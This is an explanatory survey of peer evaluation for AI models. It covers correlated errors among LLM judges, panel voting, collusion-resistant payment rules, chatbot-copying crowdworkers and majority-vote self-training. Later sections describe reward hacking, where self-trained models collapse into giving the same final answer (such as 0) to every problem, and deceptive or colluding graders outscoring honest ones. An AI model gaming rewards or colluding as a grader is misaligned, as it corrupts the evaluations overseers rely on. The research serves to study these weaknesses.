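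Most of the evidence for peer ranking comes from questions that the graders could largely answer themselves. Many models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so they can grade an answer by solving the problem themselves. TruthfulQA and GSM8K are also public, so models may have seen the answers in training and had a reference to grade against. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure could inflate their correlations.

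Graders do much worse without a reference answer. The four small open models that Guerra and colleagues used as judges rated correct answers 1.6 points higher than wrong ones on a five-point scale when they had no reference answer, and 3.3 points higher when they had one. The best current models would do better on these questions, but they face the same difficulty with unsolved problems.

A ranking can match a benchmark well and still be wrong about the benchmark's hardest questions. Suppose graders mark 90 of 100 questions perfectly, but on the ten hardest they always take right answers for wrong ones and wrong answers for right ones. Model A answers 70 of the 90 and eight of the ten correctly, and model B answers 80 and two. B is better overall, with 82 correct answers to A's 78, and the graders also rank B higher, giving it 88 points and A 72. On the ten hard questions, however, they give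 B eight points and A two, although A got eight right and B only two, so someone using those grades to choose a model for an unsolved problem would pick the wrong one.

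## What does agreement show when AI models make the same mistakes?

Suppose three AI graders all report "good" for the same answer. The answer may be good, or it may contain a flaw that none of them can detect. The reports are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. Rewarding honesty doesn't help, because a grader that holds a common misconception will honestly report it.

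Collecting more reports doesn't help either. In the running example, 90% of answers are good and each grader is right 80% of the time. Suppose that three of the ten bad answers in every 100 contain a flaw that no grader notices, so every grader calls them "good". The extra agreement would be visible in the data, but the reports would be identical if those three answers were so plainly good that nobody misjudged them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a similar result for pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. Swapping which one is true can turn a shared correct answer into a shared error without changing any report. The Dawid–Skene model avoids this problem only by assuming conditional independence, which rules out the hidden flaw.

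Agreement is still evidence if shared errors are rare enough. If graders make mistakes independently, an answer that three graders all call "good" has a 0.2% chance of being bad. With the hidden flaws, the chance is 6%. If nine graders all call the answer "good", it rises to 20%, because nine graders all recognise an ordinary good answer only 13% of the time but always miss a hidden flaw. To judge how reliable a unanimous verdict is, we need to measure how often graders share errors, and that requires questions with reference answers.

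### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used the published answers from two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
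|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even models that err independently can choose the same wrong option more often than they would at random, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. If 70% of mistakes on a question fall on one wrong option, 20% on another and 10% on the third, two such models will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Part of the 60% may therefore come from the questions and not from any link between the models. Someone who relies on agreement is misled either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because a more varied set of models won't help much with a question that misleads everyone.

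Models from the same developer shared more errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two average models from different developers will choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average will do so 74% of the time. So the models people would most like to use as graders are the most likely to share mistakes. Even two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

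Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models using a different measure. They compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3). If two models with that accuracy agree on 88%, the measure divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible, which gives 0.067/0.187 = 0.36. The full version also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the measure rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

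Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this agreement. Two models that are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would both be wrong on about 0.1% of questions. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, both models will count as wrong on nearly all of those, usually with the same correct answer. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that come from the key.

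*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.60 to 0.69 when the most extreme questions were given less weight. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

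### How shared errors distort rankings

Kim and colleagues also used one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking the others. A wrong answer gets credit if the judge gave the same answer, and a right answer gets none if the judge got the question wrong. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a perfect model would score 80%, while a model that gave all the same answers as the judge would score 100%. In their tests, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

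Much the same happens when a judge marks written answers using only its own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Llama scored 10 points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Leaving out a model's grades of itself doesn't remove this bias, because a judge can favour another developer's model that makes the same mistakes.

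### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much shared errors weaken a panel's vote. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli used their majority label as the reference answer.

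If we write 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, we can calculate the correlation between any two judges' errors. Averaging the votes of *k* independent judges divides the variance of the error by *k*. If the average correlation is *r*, it divides the variance by only

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The average correlation between the panel's nine judges was 0.391, so they had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same average correlation would have 1.95, and no number of them could have more than 1/0.391 = 2.56.

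The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, not how often a majority is right, so Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same error rates as the real ones but voted independently. The tests covered three sets of sentence pairs (the third uses a slightly different task) and RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two AI responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
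|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the prediction on the sentence pairs, and 7 points less accurate on RewardBench.

Some items are hard for every judge, so the judges' errors would coincide even if nothing else linked them. To account for this, the simulation gave each judge separate error rates for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators. This explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI, or 14% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. But the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than this.

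On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges would have been right on about 99.98%. Unanimity was still a useful sign, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other items. Someone who checked all 681 items on which the judges disagreed would find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors but miss the 29 unanimous ones.

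Neither rewording the prompt nor making the output more random made much difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94. Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Gorbett and colleagues also found, with 15 open models, that pairs from different families had less correlated errors but accepted the same false statements nearly as often as pairs from one family.

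### Are people any more independent?

By the same formula, panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people. Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels at random from the pool of 100 for each item, rather than following individual annotators. A simulated panel can't reproduce the errors that two particular people share because they went to the same school or read the same newspaper. The reference answer is also the majority view of the same 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

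The size of the gap on MNLI is also a poor guide to ordinary questions, because the sentence pairs come from ChaosNLI, a collection made for studying human disagreement. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If 55 people chose one label and 45 another, a panel of models that sides with the 45 may be reading the sentence reasonably. The correlation is harder to dismiss, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items and 1.99 on RewardBench, whose reference answers are much less open to dispute.

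The comparison with the best single judge also understates the panel's practical value, because nobody can identify the best judge without reference answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel, at 72.0%, beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

### Asking the same models many times

A cheaper way to get more votes is to ask the same model repeatedly. *Consensus is Not Verification* tested this with five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered 335 yes-or-no questions 25 times, and the researchers combined the answers from each model and from all five together. They tried five rules:

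- take the majority answer
- take the most confident answer
- weight each vote by the model's stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expected its answer to be
- take the surprisingly popular answer.

No rule was consistently more accurate than a single response. For example, on BoolQ, a set of factual questions, GPT-oss-120B was right 80.1% of the time when it answered once and 80.0% by majority vote over 25 answers. Its votes hardly varied. Across all models and questions, raising the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

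With 100 questions or fewer in each set, the margins of error were often 8 to 10 points either way. The study could therefore rule out large, reliable gains, but not gains as small as the 0.5 to 1.5 points that Ai and colleagues got from weighting different models.

Some of the four question sets are also weaker tests than they appear. One covered events that happened after the models' training. Single responses were right about half the time, and so was every way of combining them. The researchers call this the clearest negative test, but the same result would occur if the models' answers were independent random guesses.

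Another set contained 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, while a coin toss would score 50%. The surprisingly popular rule was wrong so often that choosing the opposite of its answer scored 80%. Just reversing each model's majority vote would have scored 71% to 91%. The results were probably worse than chance because the exam's creators kept only questions that leading models had failed, and models tend to prefer the wrong answer on yes-or-no questions they fail.

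The low scores are still good evidence of shared errors. The five models came out after the exam, so its creators couldn't have chosen questions specifically to defeat them. If mistakes didn't carry over from one model to another, the newer models should have scored at least 50%.

Models in the study also had to choose A, B, C or D after reading 32 random characters, with no right answer. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The correction allows for each model's preference for certain letters, so these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, but the test doesn't measure how many mistakes on real questions have the same cause.

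*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. It suggests that agreement may still be useful as a warning that a question needs checking.

### Do newer models still fail together?

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. All 67 failed the same 17 questions, so any rule that picks one of the models' answers could have been right on at most 94.8% of the questions. A few of the 17 may reflect a faulty answer key or automatic marking errors. With so few cases, the underlying rate of questions that all the models fail could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

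Researchers usually report correlations between pairs of models, but these don't determine how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. If A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 2 and 3, at least one model is right on every question. If C misses 1 and 4 instead, all three fail on question 1. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases. On MATH-500, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, but they did so on 5.2%.

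At least one model in a group often has the right answer, but it is hard to tell which one. On a mix of four easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while 96.7% of the questions got a right answer from at least one model. Chen tried four automatic ways of deciding which model to trust on each question, but none clearly beat using the best model every time.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. The models that answered most alike were generally similar in ability rather than from the same company.

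Judges with different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted rating and writes no text. They took 84 ratings on which Jev was confident but wrong, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rate the same items. These models repeated Jev's wrong rating 96.0% of the time. The expected rate if the errors were independent was 50.3%, based on how often the models gave that rating to similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

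Some of these ratings may not be errors. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. But the models rarely split as the people did, though they could have. Taking the median rating of several judges never gave a statistically significant improvement over the most accurate judge.

### When voting still helps

Panels have a better record against the average judge than against the best one. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets, but notes that the study compared the panels with the average judge. The Colombian results from Manrique and colleagues fit this pattern. Their majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and almost 10 points above the average, which is a large gain for someone who doesn't know which model is best, although they conclude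 that majority voting doesn't help.

Voting also has a good record in mathematics. *Consensus is Not Verification* attributes this to proof checkers and other tools that can filter out wrong answers. Such tools help, but a vote on the final number can work without them if the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong number more than 15% of the time, the most common answer will usually be correct, even though most answers are wrong.

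A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree with each other. In this respect such questions are the least favourable setting for voting, though the paper calls them the most favourable. Its results may not carry over to questions with many possible answers, where wrong answers can differ.

Wrong answers can also cluster. The same paper examined problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a single answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses, compared with 20% to 63% on AIME, a harder competition. When several models failed the same problem in the standard set, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Independent mistakes would rarely produce the same number, so this agreement is stronger evidence of shared errors than agreement on multiple-choice questions.

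Combining numerical estimates can improve accuracy when models err in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of the three estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the errors partly cancelled. The 15 small models that made rough estimates tended to miss in the same direction, and averaging can't remove a shared error. The estimates alone don't show whether the models' errors are shared or cancel out.

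### Correcting for shared errors

Kohli tried other ways of combining votes, which could in principle make up for some of the correlation, but they helped little. The Dawid–Skene model scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than the majority vote, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly better. It never closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers did no better. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

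CARE, a 2025 method from Zhao and colleagues, models what the judges' scores have in common besides answer quality. According to Kohli, it reduced errors by up to 25%. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as the other methods but did not test it on the panel.

Methods like this are most promising when some graders are more closely linked than others. In the earlier example, grader A was accurate, while two weaker graders, B and C, always gave the same report. Such a method could count B and C as one grader and stop them from outvoting A. But if all three had the same misconception, nothing in their reports would distinguish it from a correct belief they all shared.

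Some methods therefore estimate the shared error by comparing the judges with an outside reference set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people or models who made the set share the judges' biases, the correction will be wrong, with no sign of the problem. The paper proposes a way to estimate how much the set shares those biases, but every real panel of judges it tested failed the preliminary check that the estimate requires.

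## How can graders gain by colluding, and what limits it?

Graders collude when they raise their scores together through a shared strategy other than honest reporting. They may agree on the strategy in advance, as when friends arrange to praise one another's work, or adopt it without communicating because each relies on the same easy cue, such as answer length. AI models can gradually adopt a shared strategy during training that rewards agreement. A scoring rule that makes honesty an equilibrium ensures only that no grader gains by deviating alone when the others are honest, so it may not prevent any of these forms of collusion.

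### Paying for near-agreement

*Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, by Jurca and Faltings, gives the example of a homeowner who reviews a plumber. She thinks the plumber has an 80% chance of being good. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time and bad ones 15% of the time. A review site pays her $2.62 if she and another client both report "bad", $1.54 if both report "good", and nothing if their reports differ. If the other client is honest, she earns $1 more on average by telling the truth than by lying, whether the work she received was good or bad. But if all clients report "bad", each receives $2.62 every time, compared with an average of about $1.40 when all are honest.

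To remove this temptation, Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, compare each report with at least three others and pay for it only when exactly one of them disagrees. Even good plumbers sometimes do a bad job, so honest reports are often nearly unanimous and earn the payment. Clients who all agree to say the same thing are completely unanimous, so they earn nothing. With four clients, the payments are as follows:

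| Reports from the other three clients | Payment for "good" | Payment for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| None says "good" | A tiny amount | $0 |
| One says "good" | $0 | $12.37 |
| Two say "good" | $6.29 | $0 |
| All three say "good" | $0 | A tiny amount |

Honest clients now average about $1.82. If everyone always says "good", they all earn nothing, and anyone who switches to "bad" earns the tiny amount. Honesty is the only equilibrium in which all four clients follow the same fixed rule. In a cheaper version, which costs about $1.30 per report, clients who all always give the same answer earn slightly less than honest ones.

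Clients can still beat the more expensive version if they take different roles. Suppose three say "bad" and one says "good", whatever their experiences. The three earn $12.37 each, and the fourth earns the tiny amount, which is more than the fourth would get by switching. If they take turns in the fourth role, they average $9.28, about five times the honest payment. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment rule can make honesty the only equilibrium when all the graders can plan different roles in advance. But the designer can make this plan unstable by paying the tiny amount for unanimous reports instead. The fourth client then gains by joining the other three, and all four end up earning almost nothing.

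Assigning roles is harder than agreeing on one rule for everyone. Someone could publish a blog post telling every client to say "bad", but they would have to know who the clients are to give them different instructions.

### How many graders must be honest?

With four reports, one grader who is always honest is enough to make honesty the only equilibrium for the other three. But each of the three still relies on the others to be honest. Jurca and Faltings therefore also look for payments that make honesty the best choice whatever the other colluders do. They prove that no such payments exist if more than half of the graders collude, because the colluders can then offset any pattern of honest reports. In simulations of 5,000 random problems, this protection added almost nothing to the cost until about a third of the graders colluded, after which the cost rose steeply.

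One person may also control several fake accounts and care only about their total earnings. In theory, a single honest report from someone else is enough to make honesty the best strategy for the accounts together. In the plumber example with six reports, however, the largest payment needed rises from $45.54 when one person controls three of the reports to $5,569 when one person controls five.

These payments make honesty worth only $1 more than lying. Jurca and Faltings cite a 2004 news report that some authors wrote fake Amazon reviews to promote their own books or attack rival ones. If a fake review were worth $50 to its author, the four-client payments would have to be 50 times as large and would cost about $91 per honest review.

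The designer must also know the probabilities the clients use, as in Miller and colleagues' original method. Removing a bad equilibrium doesn't guarantee that people will find the good one. In Gao and colleagues' Halloween experiment, two rules that made unanimous claims unattractive prevented them, but no group settled on honest reporting.

### When half of the models deceive

Qiu and colleagues scored AI models' free-text answers by how well each answer helped an expert model predict other answers, and found that the share of honest participants mattered here too. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered each question, and the researchers told one, two or three of them to deceive. They repeated the test with two expert models of very different sizes.

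| Deceptive copies out of four | Higher scores with a 7B expert | Higher scores with a 360M expert |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest copies | Honest copies |
| Two | Deceptive copies | Honest copies |
| Three | Deceptive copies | Mixed results |

With the 7B expert, deceptive copies scored higher than honest ones even when the copies were evenly split. Siding with the majority can't explain this, because every copy had one other copy on its side and two against it. The reason may be that agreement raises a score more when the expert gives the answer a low probability, which was also suggested earlier as the reason wrong answers scored well with a 7B expert.

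With the 360M expert, when three copies were deceptive, they sometimes outscored the honest one. Even then, a copy generally lost points by switching from honesty to deception while the other answers stayed the same, so a deceptive copy could outscore its honest peer and still have scored higher by being honest.

The deceptive copies had no way to coordinate, so this was a mild test of collusion. If models all gave the same false answer with the same false reasoning, each model's answer would be much easier to predict from the others. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone. They suggest looking for guarantees like those for computer networks that keep working when a limited number of machines send false messages.

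### A cue that both graders can see

In the running example, suppose that half of the answers are long and that length is unrelated to quality. If both graders say "good" exactly when an answer is long, they always match on the same answer and match half the time on different answers. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.065 for honest graders. The determinant of their reports is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 × 0 = 0.25, compared with 0.0324 for honest graders. The determinant payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, so colluding graders receive about 60 times the honest payment.

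This is consistent with the proofs that no strategy earns a higher reward than honesty under these rules, because they assume that a grader can learn about a peer's report only through the grader's own signal of quality. Length gives both graders a much better way to predict each other's reports.

A grader who is alone in grading by length earns nothing on average, because honest peers ignore length. But if a share *c* of graders do it, each averages 0.5*c*, while an honest grader averages 0.065(1 − *c*). Grading by length then earns more than honest grading once *c* is above about 11%. Under the determinant payment, which favours strong agreement even more, the threshold is below 2%. A few lazy graders who happen to use the same shortcut could make it the better-paid strategy for everyone.

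A designer who knows about the cue can remove its advantage by comparing only answers of the same length. Two graders who go by length then always agree, whether they grade the same answer or different ones, so they score zero, while honest graders still average 0.065.

### Workers who ask the same chatbot

A chatbot can provide this kind of cue for almost any question. Some clients on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk pay a worker only if another worker gives the same answer. Two workers who don't know each other can pass this check by pasting answers from the same chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, which found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarising task.

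Zhang and colleagues propose that the requester, the person who pays for the labels, also ask a language model to label the questions. They then adapt the correlated agreement mechanism:

1. Pick a question that a worker and a peer both answered, and add a point if their reports agree.
2. Pick another question that the peer answered and to which the language model gave the same label as the first.
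3. Subtract a point if the worker's report on the first question agrees with the peer's report on the second.
4. Repeat this for many questions, and average the results.

As in the original mechanism, two reports count as agreeing if they occur together more often than expected by chance. The chance rate is now calculated among questions that the language model gave the same label. Workers who copy the chatbot therefore gain and lose equally often, provided that the requester's labels match the ones they copied.

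Workers who copy from a chatbot can still score higher than honest workers if the requester's own copy of the chatbot's labels doesn't closely match theirs. Suppose two workers paste identical chatbot labels that are "good" half the time and unrelated to quality, and the requester's copy differs from theirs on 10% of questions. The workers average 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, almost three times the honest score in the running example. The requester's labels would have to match theirs about 97% of the time for honest work to score higher. Workers who ask the chatbot separately would get slightly different labels, which would lower their score.

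The method also gives honest workers little reward when the chatbot is nearly always right. If the chatbot is perfect, every question it labels "good" has a good answer. Honest workers whose mistakes are independent then agree no more often on the same question than on different ones, so they score zero. The method therefore suits tasks where people know or feel something that the chatbot's labels don't capture, such as which of two answers they prefer.

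Zhang and colleagues tested the requester's labels on two datasets. One contains Mechanical Turk workers' judgments of whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other contains people's comparisons of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Accounting for labels from another run of the same chatbot reduced the correlation between chatbot labels but didn't remove it. After this adjustment, though, two people's labels were more strongly related to each other than a chatbot's labels were to a person's. That is enough for honest workers to earn more than those who copy the chatbot or guess on some or all questions.

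A worker can still cheat by combining their own judgement with the chatbot's, for example by marking a comment as toxic if either they consider it toxic or the chatbot labels it toxic. Zhang and colleagues prove that such mixtures can sometimes score higher than honesty when the requester's labels don't fully account for the correlation between the workers' chatbots. They say that catching every kind of cheating may require a lot of checking against reference answers.

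### How well the method finds cheaters

Nobody knew which of the real workers had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The following table gives the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Scoring workers at random would give 0.50. In a tenth of the mixes of cheaters, the result was at or below the number in brackets.

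| | Output agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Adjusted for chatbot labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred AI answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

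For the comments, the adjustment improved the average by only 0.01 or 0.02. It helped much more with preferences between AI answers, where the unadjusted methods sometimes ranked the cheaters above the real workers. The Dawid–Skene model often did better than the new method when none of the cheaters used a chatbot.

These tests favoured the method because the requester used the same model as the cheaters. In practice, the requester would have to guess which chatbot the workers use, and they may not all use the same one. Labelling half the questions was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and 20% was sometimes enough. But even a result of 0.85 means that a cheater outscores a real worker in about one comparison out of seven, so the scores are more useful for deciding whose work to examine than for refusing to pay someone.

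### Training a model to agree with itself

A single AI model can learn to collude with itself if training rewards its answers for matching one another. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward to train models on test questions without showing them the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

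| Percentage of answers correct | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

The gains were large in mathematics (the first three columns) and much smaller on the science questions in GPQA, where the Qwen model got slightly worse. Single answers after training were more accurate than the majority vote before training, so training did more than make the model consistently give its original majority answer.

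A majority-vote reward is output agreement between copies of one model, so it has the same uninformative equilibria. The surest way for the model to earn it is to give the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward on 17,398 competition problems. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while its reward rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

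Other models collapsed but could still reason. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same after deriving the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. All its responses to these questions ended in 0, so each received the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behaviour on mathematics problems. The paper's own method was more stable and usually gave better results than majority voting, even when the majority-vote model also trained on rephrased questions.

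Subtracting the agreement between answers to different questions, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, would remove the reward for always answering 0. But the model could still learn to base its answer on a shared cue, such as the first number in each question. Its answers to the same question would always match, and its answers to different questions usually wouldn't, so it would score almost as high as possible without solving anything.

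Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training, before it collapses. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which studies rewards that need no correct answers, also describes early success followed by collapse, and finds that small training sets prevent the collapse. This may partly explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small sets of test questions, got lasting gains.

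### When wrong votes cancel out

Training on majority-vote labels helps a surprising amount, given how often those labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that each training step adds up the changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the whole model. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless other wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

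The combined effect of 256 questions is 256 times that of a single question if they all push in the same direction, but only about 16 times (the square root of 256) if they push in unrelated directions, because most of the effects cancel. Useful changes tend to be shared across questions, so they can outweigh the errors even when many labels are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the update from majority votes with that of the update from correct answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Across five models, the estimated cosine for large batches was 1, within the margin of error.

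They then deliberately changed some of the correct labels to wrong ones. In one version, they picked these labels at random. In the other, they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Share of labels changed | Cosine with random errors | Cosine with errors based on length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

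Random errors in 30% of the labels did not change the direction of training, but the same share of errors based on length turned it slightly away from the correct answers. A consistently biased grader can therefore do more harm as a source of rewards than one that makes many more random mistakes.

Training on the correct answers still gave better results. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy over 64 responses on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with correct answers. Matching directions at each step did not lead to the same final model, and Wilson and colleagues found that the errors build up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They ran these training experiments on only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

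Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail where a misconception affects many questions, or where the model sees the same questions so often that its errors accumulate. They therefore recommend fresh and varied questions. This advice is hard to reconcile with the finding that small training sets prevent collapse, since a model trained for long on a small set sees the same questions repeatedly.

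*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the majority answer is more likely to be wrong on harder questions. Rewarding that wrong answer makes it more common, so its majority grows in the next round. The paper proposes giving more weight to responses that pass a check with an outside tool.

Without such outside evidence, more votes can correct only some of the errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes majorities that are wrong by chance, because the model wrote too few responses, from those that would still be wrong after any number of responses. The paper's training method makes smaller changes to the model when the vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 tests. It addresses only the chance errors, because the votes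 alone generally can't show that the model's usual answer is wrong.

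## How much outside checking does peer evaluation still need?

A teacher may not have time to mark 300 essays, but she can probably mark 30. Peer prediction makes no use of those marks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that anyone who can check even a few answers may do better to rely on those checks instead of peer prediction.

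### Flat pay and spot checks

In one scheme, graders receive a flat wage for most reports. The designer picks the remaining reports at random, has a trusted grader evaluate the same answers, and pays according to how well the two evaluations match. Graders don't know in advance which reports the designer will check.

A grader who skips the work saves effort on every answer but loses rewards only on the checked ones. Honest work is therefore the best choice if the chance of a check is at least

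cost of effort / (expected reward for honest work when checked − best expected reward without effort).

Other graders' reports don't affect any of these quantities, so the condition holds whatever the others do.

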